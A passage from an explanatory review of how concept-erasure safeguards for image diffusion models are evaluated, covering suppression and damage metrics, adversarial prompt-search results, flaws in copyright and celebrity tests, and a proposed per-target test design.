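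For each target, Chatthee and colleagues generated 100 images and counted how many still showed it. They measured damage with CMMD, which compares the altered model's images as a group with the original model's. A lower score means the two groups are more alike. For celebrities, styles and characters, no other method beat PPAA on both suppression and damage. For nudity, another method, DUO, did about as well as PPAA, but it performed poorly on the other targets.

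Chatthee and colleagues tuned two of PPAA's settings on a separate group of celebrities and used the same values for every target, which may have favoured celebrities. PPAA also did much worse against a deliberate attack, in which an automated search for prompts recovered nudity in 83% of cases. The same search succeeded in 92% of cases with ESD, UCE or MACE, 47% with DUO and 8% with STEREO, which was designed to resist such searches. But STEREO changed ordinary images far more, with a CMMD of 139.5 compared with 6.4 for DUO and 1.4 for PPAA.

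No method leads on all targets in the three evaluations. Receler and PPAA come closest, but Receler damages related content and PPAA is weak against attacks. Celebrities are the easiest target when the prompt names them. All three evaluations use text prompts, so they don't test whether a safeguard stops a user from supplying a photograph of someone.

The retention sets are also incomplete. Chatthee and colleagues tested retention on 50 other celebrities and 50 other styles, but for nudity and characters they tested only everyday scenes because they found no standard set of related concepts. Their test could therefore miss a safeguard that ruins medical illustrations or classical nudes.

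### "Copyright" tests without copies

The benchmarks' copyright categories do not test for near-copies of particular works. Moon and colleagues use characters such as Mickey Mouse. *EMMA*'s copyright domain consists of brand logos, such as the one on Converse shoes. Chatthee and colleagues use Mickey Mouse, the film robot R2D2, Grumpy Cat and the MacBook laptop.

All of these are named concepts that a model can draw in many new scenes. Chatthee and colleagues detect them by asking a vision-language model whether the picture contains the character or product. The answer would be yes for an exact copy of a Mickey Mouse poster, but also for a new drawing of Mickey on a bicycle. A safeguard that blocked copies of the poster but allowed new drawings would fail this test, even though it did exactly what an item-level safeguard should do.

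The rankings may not apply to copied works either. ESD reduced the share of images with a recognisable character from 68.3% to 4.7% in the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, but it gave almost no protection against Kowalczuk and colleagues' search for memorized images. Although that search was a harder test than typed prompts, good results on characters are still weak evidence that a method prevents copying.

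### When good scores hide failures

Researchers often use a CLIP score to check that a safeguard hasn't made images irrelevant to their prompts. In *Broken Memories*, Huang and colleagues warn that a high score can hide copying. A replica usually fits its caption very well, so it scores high. Among the systems they compared on memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the unprotected model had the highest CLIP score, 32.3, although 57% of its images were copies.

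A low memorization rate can be just as misleading if the images no longer match the prompts. Huang and colleagues tested a method that reverses the guidance early in sampling. It cut the memorization rate to 9%, but the CLIP score fell to 28.5, and they judged from example pictures that the images had strayed too far from the prompts.

The paper's own safeguard measures how much the model's internal version of the image changes at each sampling step. If the change is more than three standard deviations above the average for 50 ordinary prompts, the safeguard rescales the internal image towards its normal size. For example, if the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a change of 18 is four standard deviations above average and triggers the rescaling.

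This brought the memorization rate to zero and added only about 0.01 seconds per image. But the CLIP score was 29.0, much closer to the score of the method Huang and colleagues criticised than to that of the unprotected model. They use example pictures to argue that their own method preserves the meaning of the prompts. They may be right, but the average scores aren't enough to determine whether it does.

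A better measure would count the images that both avoid copying and show what the user asked for. Suppose a model produces 50 copies and 50 new, relevant images with safeguard A, and no copies but 60 irrelevant images and 40 relevant ones with safeguard B. B has the lower memorization rate, but A gives the user more images that meet both criteria. An operator concerned only with copying might still prefer B, so researchers should report all the counts.

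Some tests also leave out the detection step. Many researchers apply a method to every memorized prompt, but a real service would first have to detect which prompts need it. Huang and colleagues included this step for methods that have a detector. On a fine-tuned model, one such method scored exactly the same as no safeguard, presumably because its detector flagged nothing.

NudeNet's false alarms can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit images. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) makes what seems a sensible compromise, using a vision-language judge as its main detector but also giving NudeNet results for comparison with older work.

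### Whose likeness researchers test

Chatthee and colleagues point out that an earlier evaluation of celebrity erasure used only three people, all white men. Results for such a narrow group are weak evidence of how well erasure works for women or people of other ethnicities. Chatthee and colleagues' own list of Barack Obama, Rihanna, Margot Robbie and David Beckham is more varied but still very short. *VisualErase* tests only one person, Taylor Swift.

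Even a random sample of three people would be too small. If a method failed for 30% of people, it would still succeed for all three about 34% of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). With 50 people, the chance of seeing no failures would be negligible.

Wei and colleagues used 50 celebrities, chosen for a balance of gender and ethnicity. They first excluded anyone Stable Diffusion could not draw reliably, so their results, like those from the 100-celebrity test, apply only to people the model can already depict.

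A detector that only picks the most likely name can miss partial resemblance. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) uses a vision-language model to rate resemblance to a celebrity from 0 to 4. It tests the erasure of ten celebrities with prompts at eight levels of complexity, and uses 15 others as the retention set. Such ratings could identify cases where a safeguard has changed someone's hair but left her face recognisable, although people would need to check the ratings.

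### A suitable test for each target

The following choices would suit an image model:

| Target | Detector | Retention set | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular work | Copy-detection score, for the whole image and its parts | New pictures of the same subject | A different picture with the same layout | A copied object in a new scene |
| A harmful category | Vision-language judge with a written policy | Medical, artistic and news images | A person in swimwear | Harm that the picture only implies |
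| A particular person | Face matching, with human review and a record of permissions | Lookalikes, namesakes and licensed uses | A twin or lookalike | The person in costume or in an unusual style |

Researchers already have some software for running such tests. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) combines twelve suppression methods and nine measures in one program, and other researchers can add their own. But its public leaderboard covers only nudity, and Mansi and colleagues leave a wider range of concepts to future work.

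No published comparison yet runs the same methods on memorized works, harmful categories and real people, with a suitable detector and retention set for each. Such a comparison should include a harm-agnostic method such as the Safe Denoiser, whose developers measured its effect on nudity but showed only example pictures for a painting and a real person. Stable Diffusion 1.4 would be a practical starting point because researchers already have 500 memorized prompts, several sets of nudity prompts and a list of 200 celebrities for it. They would still need to add photographs as inputs and assemble most of the retention sets.
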